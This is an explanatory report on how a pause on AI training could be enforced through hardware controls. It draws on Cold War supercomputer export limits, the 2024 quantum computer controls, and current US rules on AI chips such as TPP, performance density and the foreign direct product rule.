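# Restricting AI computing hardware: what export controls and chip governance teach about enforcing a pause on AI training

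## What would a pause on AI training restrict, and why start with the hardware?

A pause on AI training would halt the computation that produces new and more capable AI models. It could last for a fixed term or until governments judge that development can safely resume, and most versions would let people keep using existing models. No government has ordered a pause, but several groups have drafted treaties that would. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that these drafts rely largely on controlling hardware. That hardware is the AI chip, a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks.

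Governments have some experience restricting computing hardware. They restricted trade in powerful computers during the Cold War, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China. A pause would go further than either, because it would apply to chips that people already own and use.

### Training and inference

A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, a developer feeds it data (for a language model, mostly text), measures the error in the network's predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The developer repeats this an enormous number of times. The finished weights are a file, which anyone who has it can copy. Running the finished model to answer a question is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights.

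Training and inference differ greatly in scale. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the fullest case for governing AI through its hardware, estimates that one copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips for inference, while training takes thousands or tens of thousands. But a popular model runs in many copies at once. Amazon's cloud division put inference at 90% of its machine-learning workload, and Google put it at 60% of its machine-learning energy use from 2019 to 2021, before chatbots became a mass product. A pause on training would therefore leave a large share of the world's AI chips running legally, often in the same buildings as the chips it was meant to stop.

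Post-training, in which developers refine a model after its first long training run, falls between training and inference. Sastry and colleagues described it in 2024 as needing little computation by comparison. Developers have since put far more computation into one form of it, reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards the successful attempts. Those attempts are inference, which makes it harder for a pause to separate training from inference. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats the capacities to restrict training, inference and post-training separately, to show which part of AI development a given measure addresses. If a dangerous model already exists, a limit on training comes too late and the authorities have to restrict the model's use.

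### Counting computation

The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers that can have a fractional part. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, while the speed of a chip is the number it can perform per second, written FLOP/s.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that went on sale in 2022, performs at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Sastry and colleagues use an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, and assume that chips in practice reach about 30% of their peak. On a single H100 the run would therefore take:

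2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.3) ≈ 6.7 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or a little over 2,100 years.

Ten thousand H100s could finish it in about 78 days. At the rental price in the same paper, $5.60 per chip per hour, that would cost roughly $105 million.

That division only works if the chips operate as one machine. Each chip handles a slice of the data or holds a slice of the model, and the chips must exchange results at every step before starting the next. A slow link leaves expensive processors idle. Developers therefore build training clusters of thousands of chips connected by a very fast network, usually in one place. A cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon announced would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling.

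Rules can use either measure, and Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, used both. It required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and owners to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, about the speed of 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. An official can apply the speed threshold by counting chips, even if the cluster is switched off, but has to know what the cluster ran and for how long to apply the FLOP threshold.

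An H100-equivalent is a unit that measures a chip's speed relative to an H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. This makes it easy to add up stocks of different chips, but it ignores memory and network speed, which also affect how well a chip trains. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. For the H100, that is 989 × 16 = 15,824. TPP includes bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. An H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so its TPP is nearly the same in either format.

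### The supply chain

AI chips are made with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines, and the technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC of Taiwan uses the machines to fabricate processors that Nvidia, Google and others design. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs, estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the most advanced fabrication.

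The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to it and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) lists only three suppliers, with SK Hynix holding 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory on one base, a step called advanced packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative to TSMC's process at comparable scale or yield.

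TSMC dominates contract chipmaking even when the figures include chips for phones, cars and laptops. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's market share at 72.5%, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC, the largest Chinese manufacturer.

Advanced packaging is a more useful choke point than wafer fabrication for a government that wants to count AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. Nearly everything an inspector saw at a packaging plant would therefore be for AI, whereas most of the output of a leading-edge fabrication line is not. The inspector would also see the chips about eight weeks before they ship.

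The AI chip supply chain is concentrated now, but it could become less so. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both brought products made with the newest generation of manufacturing, 2 nanometres, to market before TSMC did. Those were laptop and phone processors, so TSMC keeps its hold on AI chips for now. In memory, the Chinese firm CXMT went from 4% to 10% of the ordinary DRAM market in a year, by Counterpoint Research's count, though it does not yet appear in the table for high-bandwidth memory. A concentrated supply chain can also expand quickly. By the estimates Epoch AI uses, TSMC's packaging capacity grew more than fourfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

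### Why chips are easier to control than code

AI development needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are the best place to intervene because they combine four properties. They are detectable in large clusters, which need big buildings and a great deal of electricity. They are excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it and can cut off a customer who rents it remotely. They are quantifiable, as the arithmetic above shows. And they come from the narrow supply chain just described.

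Code and data do poorly on most of these tests. Once someone has published an algorithm, anyone can copy it, and withdrawing the original achieves little. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. A trained model is no easier to restrict, because its weights are a file that a thief can steal. But a chip can do only one user's work at a time, and a shipment of ten thousand has to travel by truck or plane.

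Controlling AI chips also leaves most other computing unaffected. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. But they warn that a register of every large cluster would attract spies, that remote off-switches would attract saboteurs, and that an authority allocating computing power could abuse its role.

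The supply chain's choke points lie in the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. This gives Washington and its partners strong control over what China can buy, but nobody has comparable control over the United States. Advocates of a treaty should worry more about this imbalance.

### Denying, limiting and stopping

"Chip controls" can mean three quite different kinds of rule.

Under an export control, a government forbids its own companies, and sometimes foreign companies that use its technology, to deliver listed goods to certain buyers without a licence. Officials have to know what a chip can do, who is buying it and where it will end up. The main appeal is that they do not need consent from the buyer's government, but they do need other supplier countries to cooperate, or the buyer will buy elsewhere. The US rules of October 2022 work this way. They do not apply to chips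 that China already had, and they do not limit what American companies train at home.

Arms control limits what a state may hold, or what it may do with its holdings. The parties must know much more to verify such limits. They need a complete inventory, because verifying nine clusters is of little use if there is a tenth, and if the limit covers use, they also need to know what the chips are computing. Outsiders can learn only part of this on their own, so the state has to sign, declare its chips and let others check the declaration. It is unlikely to do so unless its rivals do the same. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates a halt. It would therefore let the United States and China each verify the other independently.

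A shutdown obligation stops an activity already under way, so the parties need current knowledge of particular machines, and then proof that those machines stay off for as long as the order lasts. This is easier than arms control in one respect, because an inspector only has to determine whether a cluster is running, not what it is computing. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the reliable last resort when other monitoring leaves doubt, since a facility's operator can cut power to all its chips from a single point. Shutdown is reliable only for clusters the inspectors know about.

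A shutdown takes less knowledge to enforce, but it is harder to get governments to agree to. The state loses inference on those chips as well as training, along with the revenue and services that inference provides, and it must let foreigners monitor idle equipment worth billions. A shutdown asks a country to stop using chips it has paid for, while an export control only denies it chips it hoped to get. Experience with export controls is therefore weak evidence that governments would accept a shutdown, however well the controls work.

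Barnett and colleagues describe a moratorium on making new AI chips, which would need less consent. Rival states could use satellite images and electricity use to check that a fabrication plant had stopped, without seeing anyone's workloads. The paper even suggests that one state might impose the moratorium alone as a last resort, which seems plausible only for a state that has some control over the choke points or is prepared to use force. Existing chips would keep running. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts from 2025 of a tenfold increase in AI computing power within two years, so every year of delay leaves more chips that the moratorium wouldn't cover.

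### What better algorithms do to a hardware limit

Hardware is one of several inputs to AI development. Each year, a given level of performance takes fewer operations, and each dollar buys more of them. Some worrying capabilities have never required much computation. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, about a two-hundredth of the estimate for GPT-4. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200.

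Sastry and colleagues answer this by arguing that efficiency gains help everyone, so whoever has the most chips will still build the most capable models as long as greater scale keeps improving them. That is enough for export controls meant to keep a country ahead of a rival, but a pause is meant to keep everyone below some absolute level of capability. Even if frontier development stops, better algorithms let smaller and smaller clusters reach that level, so the compute threshold has to keep falling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as it falls, the search for hidden clusters is the first part of enforcement to fail.

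Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research on algorithms as well as training, and would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Enforcers would then have to police ideas and people again, which hardware controls were supposed to make unnecessary. A cap on chips would still help somewhat, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas at scale, but it would not stop experiments small enough to fit under the cap.

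## How were limits set for supercomputers and for quantum computers?

Any limit on computing power has to be set at a specific number, which soon becomes outdated as technology improves. Western governments restricted exports of supercomputers from the Cold War onwards, and had to raise the limit repeatedly as ordinary computers reached it. In 2024 they restricted exports of quantum computers, before anyone had built one that could break codes.

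### CoCom and the supervised supercomputer

In 1949 the United States and its allies founded CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. By the end of the 1980s it had seventeen members, including Japan and most of NATO, and the Heritage Foundation noted that all of them had to agree on what went on the banned list. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study paid for by the US government, judged CoCom's computer controls a success. It found few examples of communist countries secretly obtaining and using powerful Western machines, though it could count only known cases.

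The supercomputer controls were easy to run because there were few machines to control. Each cost tens of millions of dollars, and until the early 1980s a few American firms made nearly all of them. After Japanese companies entered the market, the United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to coordinate supercomputer exports, including those to the non-communist countries that CoCom did not cover. For seven years the two governments worked from an unpublished list of the ten or so fastest machines. American manufacturers complained that licensing looked arbitrary and that Japan was treating their Japanese rivals more leniently.

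A country that Washington did not fully trust could still buy a supercomputer if it accepted a safeguard plan. Depending on the country, the plan could include 24-hour surveillance of the machine, software that logged its activity for later review, and limits on who could use it. Safeguards also applied to machines in the supplier countries. The State Department's *Domestic Safeguards for Supercomputers* (1985), the minutes of a secret meeting in Washington, records that the existing arrangements denied access to nationals of the countries CoCom targeted, and that Japan had already refused three dozen visa applications on those grounds.

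India was the test case for supercomputer limits. It wanted at least two of the machines to forecast the monsoon, but they could also help design nuclear weapons, and American officials feared the technology would reach the Soviet Union. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported a tentative agreement in December 1986 on safeguards for one $15 million machine, after a year of deadlock. The two governments signed in October 1987. By then India had accepted a less powerful model than the dual-processor Cray it had first requested, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*.

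This is a close precedent for supervising a training cluster, since a government let outsiders restrict how it used a computer on its own soil. But India accepted the conditions to get a machine it did not have. The method also suited a market in which each sale involved diplomacy, and that market soon disappeared.

### A number for speed

In January 1985 the US Commerce Department began lifting export controls on personal computers, because factories in many countries were making them by the million. Officials then needed a line between the computers they could still restrict and the ones they could not. In 1988 Congress required a published definition of a supercomputer, and Commerce proposed a threshold of 160 million floating-point operations a second, the theoretical peak of the Cray-1, a machine from the 1970s.

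In 1990, CoCom adopted a new measure called composite theoretical performance. It is the rate at which a computer's hardware could in principle carry out operations, adjusted for the length of the numbers and expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The measure excludes software and mostly excludes how the machine's parts are connected, which made it simple to apply to any design. TPP, the measure in today's rules for AI chips, is similarly simple to apply.

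The United States and Japan replaced their list of machines with a limit of 195 MTOPS in June 1991. Workstation makers soon found that their desktop products counted as supercomputers. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, one of these makers, in early 1993, an employee asked him to raise the limit. His administration proposed 2,000 MTOPS, Japan objected, and the two governments settled on 1,500, which took effect in February 1994.

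CoCom dissolved that year because its members no longer agreed on which countries to restrict. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is much looser. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for Congress, explains that members share lists of sensitive goods and report some of their sales, but each decides for itself what to license. No member can veto another's export, and one country can make a sale that another has just refused.

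### Tiers, notices and visits

In January 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Exports to Tier 1, which covered Western Europe, Japan and other close allies, needed no licence. Exports to Tier 2, which included South America and South-East Asia, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 held about fifty countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Sales there needed a licence above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and above 2,000 for military buyers. Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, could buy essentially nothing.

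Between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, the exporter had to judge whether a tier 3 buyer was civilian. This soon failed to keep computers out of military research. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers without a licence and installed them at Arzamas-16, the site where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb. The United States demanded them back, but after two years of negotiation it settled for Russia moving them to a commercial computing centre in the same town. A Sun Microsystems computer found at a Chinese military research institute was returned.

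Congress responded with a provision in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998, which became law in November 1997. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If any reviewing agency objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. Commerce also had to visit every such machine after delivery.

*Export Controls* (1999), a report from Congress's audit office (then called the General Accounting Office), counted 938 notices in a little over a year. The agencies let 828 sales proceed and demanded licence applications for 101. Of those 101, Commerce approved 16, refused 6 and sent 79 back without a decision, which in practice blocked those sales. Some exporters then shipped machines just under 2,000 MTOPS instead.

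The visits went worse. In the law's first year, exporters shipped 390 machines that required a visit, and officials completed 104 visits. Of the 390 machines, 191 went to China, where officials visited one. Chinese authorities allowed no visits to computers shipped before a June 1998 agreement. Most of the later shipments lacked the Chinese certificate that the agreement called for, because the US government did not require exporters to obtain one until February 1999. By January 2002, the backlog was about 700 visits.

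A completed visit did not prove much either. The official checked the serial number and location, asked who had remote access, and looked for signs of military activity, such as security that seemed too strict for a commercial site. All 104 completed visits were favourable, although a check still in progress found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers on to a military user. GAO testified to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2000) that the visits could detect a computer that had been moved but did "not verify computer end use". The safeguard plans of the 1980s had tried to verify end use by watching the machine continuously, which was impractical for hundreds of new machines a year.

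The Commerce Department warned that as computers became faster and less expensive, it would soon be impossible to visit every machine above the performance limit Congress had set. GAO replied that the department had no analysis showing when this would happen. A higher limit would have required fewer visits.

### The lower bound of controllability

Goodman and colleagues developed a test for whether such a limit is worth having. There must be an important military use that requires a powerful computer, a hostile country able to pursue that use, and a practical way to keep that country from getting the computer. They used the test to derive a range in which a sensible limit could fall.

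The bottom of the range is the lower bound of controllability, the performance that buyers can get despite the controls. A limit set below it burdens exporters without stopping any buyer. The bound is the speed of the fastest machine that is too widespread to police or that countries of concern already have from their own or other uncontrolled sources. Whether a machine is too widespread depends on its size and price, how many units and dealers there are, and how easily a buyer can expand it. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a new model becomes too widespread to police about two years after its launch.

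Military uses set the top of the range. The researchers asked people who did the work how much computing power they needed at minimum, and it was often far less than they had. The designers of the F-22 fighter used a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS, and by August 2000 a single mass-market processor reached 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. The minimum for a given task also falls over time because people find better algorithms. The range therefore tends to narrow from both ends, unless new tasks appear that need more power.

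In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. A group of research uses, including sonar and radar signal processing, needed at least about 7,000, and a group of battlefield uses needed at least about 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 was therefore reasonable then. But Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before 2000, so they urged the government to review the limit every year. Nearly all the basic work in nuclear weapons design and codebreaking, the main reasons for the controls in the Cold War, was already possible on machines below the bound.

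Three years later, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, found the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They found many military uses for fast computers, but had much more difficulty finding one that was extremely important, that a hostile country was capable of pursuing, and that would be badly held back without a machine that governments could still control.

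Applying the test also took information that the government lacked. Anyone could estimate the lower bound from sales figures and product announcements. Estimating the upper bound required knowing which countries could use which computers for what, and when Goodman, Wolcott and Homer asked US agencies, they got few answers. Officials could measure what was on the market much better than the danger, and they based the limit on the market.

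### How clusters overtook the limit

The successive limits show the pattern most clearly. The figures for what was available come from Goodman and colleagues, GAO, and McLoughlin and Fergusson.

| Date announced or in force | Limit (MTOPS) | What it covered | What buyers could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Supercomputers, under the US–Japan accord | Workstations above the limit by 1993 |
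| February 1994 | 1,500 | The same | Uncontrollable machines of 4,000–5,000 by mid-1995 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 | About 4,800, with 7,600 forecast for 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 | Clusters of up to about 70,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in tier 3 | The same clusters; single machines of 26,000 expected in early 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in tier 3 | A popular 32-processor server at about 190,000 |

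The limit rose almost a thousandfold in under eleven years, doubling about every thirteen months. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the buyers covered changed over that period.

In August 2000, the government set the limit just above 26,000 MTOPS because manufacturers had told it that an eight-processor computer of that speed would be widely available within months. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system ineffective and pointed out that a determined buyer could instead connect many small machines, each below the limit, into a cluster. A Commerce advisory committee had reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters with a combined speed of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts.

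Clusters were an imperfect substitute. Officials at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory told GAO that building a cluster was easier than running it, because without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. In 1995 Goodman and colleagues had found that about two-thirds of the military research and development they examined would run adequately on clusters or networks of uncontrollable computers. The rest included tasks that could not be divided into parts. Computers on ships and aircraft also had to be small and light. The lower bound therefore differed by kind of task, and a single speed limit could not reflect that.

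AI training needs fast connections between chips, so restricting networking equipment is one possible way to control it. Experts at the time considered the same approach for clusters, which would have meant restricting the switches and interface cards that join computers together. McLoughlin and Fergusson record the objection that these parts were cheap and available from other countries. They also report that industry thought only some of the most advanced networking equipment could be controlled, because its makers kept the designs to themselves and buyers depended on their support.

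MTOPS was also becoming less reliable as a measure. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored the time taken to fetch data from memory, so by 1997 its rating of a machine could be wrong by a factor of two. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it with adjusted peak performance, which counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. The formula multiplies each processor's rate by 0.9 if it is a vector processor, which applies one instruction to many numbers at once, or by 0.3 if it is not, and then adds the results. This measure suited scientific computing, but AI developers have since moved to numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which a chip can process very quickly while scoring modestly on a 64-bit measure.

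### A limit on quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be built from such things as superconducting circuits or single trapped atoms. Describing the joint state of n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 34 qubits that is about 17 billion numbers, or 275 gigabytes at 16 bytes each, which fits in the memory of a large conventional server. For 50 qubits it is about 18 million gigabytes. Each added qubit doubles the work of simulating the machine on a conventional computer. A large enough quantum computer should outperform any conventional one on certain problems, including breaking some widely used codes.

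Today's qubits are unreliable, so the number of qubits alone is a poor measure of what a machine can do. The usual measure of reliability is the error rate of the C-NOT gate, a basic operation that flips one qubit or leaves it alone depending on the state of another. If each gate fails once in 10,000 times, a calculation of 10,000 gates has about a 37% chance of finishing without an error. If each gate fails once in 1,000 times, a calculation of 1,000 gates has the same chance.

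On 6 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes US export controls, issued a rule that limits quantum computers by both qubit count and C-NOT error rate. According to EMSNow's *BIS Imposes New Export Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor and Additive Manufacturing Technologies*, controls begin at 34 qubits. A machine with 34 to 99 qubits needs a licence only if its error rate is one in 10,000 or lower. This threshold rises in steps with the qubit count, so the rule covers larger machines even at higher error rates, and from 2,000 qubits it applies whatever the error rate. The sliding scale makes sense because a machine with spare qubits can use groups of them to detect and correct errors.

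This limit was beyond what commercial quantum computers could do. Quantinuum's Helios, launched in November 2025, was one of the most accurate quantum computers then available. It had 98 qubits and, by the company's figures, an error rate of about eight in 10,000, so it fell outside the rule's definition.

BIS also listed equipment needed to build quantum computers. Many designs work only near absolute zero, and the rule covers refrigerators that can remove at least 600 microwatts of heat at a tenth of a degree above absolute zero for more than 48 hours. ArentFox Schiff's *Qualms About Quantum* explains that these refrigerators allow research on systems with more qubits. The list also includes chips designed to run at 4.5 degrees above absolute zero or colder, certain low-noise amplifiers, and equipment for testing wafers at very low temperatures. Few companies make these parts, as is true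 at the choke points in the AI chip supply chain. But computers that use trapped ions or neutral atoms don't need the coldest refrigerators, so controls on cooling affect some designs far more than others.

The United States adopted its quantum controls outside Wassenaar, a group that changes its lists by consensus and includes Russia. Spain, France, Britain and Canada had already adopted national controls that started at the same 34 qubits, and the Federal Register (2024) says the American rule came out of "extensive discussions with international partners". Expeditors' *BIS Adds New Controls on Advanced Technologies* (2024) describes a new framework that lets exporters ship certain items without individual licences to partner countries that have harmonised their controls on them. In November 2025 the European Union added quantum computers and their cryogenic equipment to its common control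 list, so member states no longer had to rely on separate national ones. The United States had also used its blacklist, adding Chinese organisations in March 2025 partly over their work on quantum technology.

BIS was more lenient with foreign scientists than the supercomputer regime had been. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. For some quantum technology and software, BIS (2024) issued a general licence that allows this but requires annual reports. In 1985, Japan had turned such people away at the border. BIS was probably more lenient because the field is young, and a ban on foreign researchers would have hurt American quantum laboratories immediately while protecting against machines that did not yet exist.

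### Could a quantum computer train a large model?

Nothing so far suggests that developers could get around a pause on AI training by moving the work to quantum computers. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, while a quantum computer at the rule's strictest error rate can run around 10,000 gates before an error becomes likely. A gate is not the same as an arithmetic operation, but no plausible conversion between them closes a gap of that size. Error correction would allow much longer calculations, but it requires many more qubits. In an experiment published in 2024, Google used 101 physical qubits on its Willow chip to store a single error-corrected qubit.

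Training also requires enormous amounts of text, and there is no known fast way to load ordinary data into a quantum computer. The strongest claim that quantum computers can help with training came in April 2025, when Chinese researchers said they had used Origin Wukong, a 72-qubit machine, to fine-tune a language model with a billion weights. The quantum chip handled a small added component and conventional computers did the rest, so an inspector monitoring the conventional computers could have seen most of the training run. A pause agreed now could leave quantum computers unrestricted, with a commitment to reconsider if someone trains a large model faster on one than on AI chips.

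### Following the market or getting ahead of it

The supercomputer limit had to follow the market because denying buyers something they can get elsewhere achieves nothing. The quantum limit doesn't face this pressure for now, because there are no mass-produced quantum computers for a buyer to join together and few exporters are losing sales. But officials may have guessed wrong about which designs and measurements will matter. The lower bound of controllability also depends on what rivals make for themselves, and China builds its own quantum computers, so the limit on finished machines may achieve less than the controls on parts.

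A limit on AI training falls between the two cases. The chips are already in use in very large numbers, as commodity processors were in the 1990s, but the capabilities that advocates of a pause fear most do not exist yet. A treaty would also change what determines the lower bound. The United States kept raising its limit because processors kept getting faster and nobody was trying to slow them down. If the chip-making countries all restrained production, the bound would depend on how many chips a violator could gather without inspectors counting them, and it would not have to rise every year.

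The top of the range would still fall as algorithms improve. The supercomputer regime offers no experience of this, because every change to its main speed limit from 1991 onwards was an increase that exporters were asking for. Under a pause, each reduction would outlaw training on clusters that their owners had built within the rules.

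## How do today's export controls on AI chips work?

In late August 2022 the United States told Nvidia and AMD by letter that they needed licences to send their most powerful AI chips to China. It published its first general rule on AI chips on 7 October. A chip needed a licence for China if it both scored at least 4,800 on the measure that became TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS included the link speed because training requires many chips to work as one machine. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training, scored 4,992 and had a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. BIS reviewed applications for China under a presumption of denial, meaning it refuses unless the applicant gives a strong reason not to.

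A chip had to meet both conditions to be restricted, so Nvidia could avoid the rule by designing chips that met only one. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its link slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. In March 2023 it announced the H800, an H100 slowed in the same way. Both chips did the calculations for AI training as fast as the originals. A slower link makes a large cluster less efficient, but engineers can recover part of the loss by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data.

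### Performance density

BIS removed link speed from the test a year later. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in effect since 17 November 2023, uses TPP together with performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. (The area counts only silicon made with the transistor designs of roughly the 16-nanometre generation and later.) The rule sorts chips for data centres into two classes:

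| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needs for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS 25 days ahead, and a licence if BIS objects |
| 1,600 or more, but below 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS 25 days ahead, and a licence if BIS objects |

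The H100's TPP of 15,824 is more than three times the top limit, so the chip needs a licence whatever its density. That density is about 19.4 (15,824 ÷ 814 square millimetres of silicon).

Density matters for smaller chips. If a designer cut the H100 into four equal parts and sold them separately, each would have a TPP of 3,956, below 4,800, and a buyer could connect four of them to recover the original speed. But each part would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4 and the rule would still apply. To bring one of these smaller chips below the lowest density limit without slowing it down, the designer would have to spread it over almost 2,500 square millimetres of silicon, about three times the area of an H100. The supercomputer limits had no such provision, and buyers got around them by joining small machines together.

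Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new rule. It uses the same area of silicon as the H100 but performs only 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is about 2.9, just below the 3.2 at which the rule would have covered a chip of its speed. The table shows how the two rules treated Nvidia's chips.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Under the 2022 rule | Under the 2023 rule |
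|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, which makes it a poor chip for training. But its memory is faster, delivering about 4,000 gigabytes a second to the H100's 3,350. A language model has to read its weights from memory for each piece of text it generates, so memory speed often limits inference speed, and the H20 can match or beat the H100 at inference. BIS's limit restricted training chips but left inference largely unrestricted. This made it less effective at restricting training as developers used more inference in reinforcement learning. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed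 a licence for the H20 too, because of the chip's memory and link speeds. American export law allows BIS to impose such a requirement on a named company without publishing a rule.

### Chips made outside the United States

A government ordinarily controls what leaves its own territory, but most AI chips never enter the United States. TSMC fabricates them in Taiwan, and other Asian companies build them into servers. BIS controls these chips through the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies American export law to foreign-made items produced directly from specified American software or technology, or in a plant whose essential equipment came from such technology. Chip designers rely on American design software, and every advanced fabrication plant uses American tools to deposit, etch or inspect layers of material. TSMC therefore needs an American licence to send a restricted chip from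 Taiwan to China. If it shipped without one, the US government could fine it or cut off its supply of tools.

BIS used a version of the rule in 2020 to stop TSMC making chips for Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend AI chips. In October 2022 it wrote new versions for AI chips and supercomputers. It can also apply the rule to particular customers on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign organisations. BIS did this in October 2023 to two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a bulletin from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Any foundry that uses American technology to make chips for these companies needs a licence to deliver the chips.

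National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a restricted chip made abroad stays under American law even after someone builds it into a foreign-made board or server. In principle, American law also covers chips made in China. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American law, because they had probably been made with American software or tools. BIS can enforce this against a company that does business in the United States, but it has little means of enforcing it against a laboratory in Shenzhen that does none.

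### Memory, tools and foundries

Limiting finished chips does little if the buyer can make its own, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also restricts what is needed to make them. The October 2022 rules covered equipment for advanced Chinese fabrication plants and barred American citizens and residents from helping those plants without a licence. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, with a limit on bandwidth per square millimetre low enough to cover every type then in production. Two of the memory's three makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean, but BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) also extended the foreign direct product rule, so they need American licences to sell the memory to China. The limit does not apply to memory already mounted beside a processor, so Chinese buyers could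 still get it inside an H20.

The December 2024 rules added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and about 140 organisations to the controls. They still allowed some trade in older technology. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes an exception for sales to less advanced plants. It also describes eight "red flags" that exporters must check for in a transaction.

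The most important chipmaking tool, the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, comes from the Dutch company ASML, and no American company makes one. The Dutch government has withheld permission since 2019 for ASML to send these machines to China, and ASML has never shipped one there. Older machines that use deep ultraviolet light can also produce fairly advanced chips if the operator exposes each layer several times. The Netherlands began requiring licences for the more advanced of these machines in September 2023, and a year later added two older models that the United States had already restricted. Japan, whose companies make much of the world's equipment for coating, etching and cleaning wafers, began licensing exports of 23 types of equipment in July 2023.

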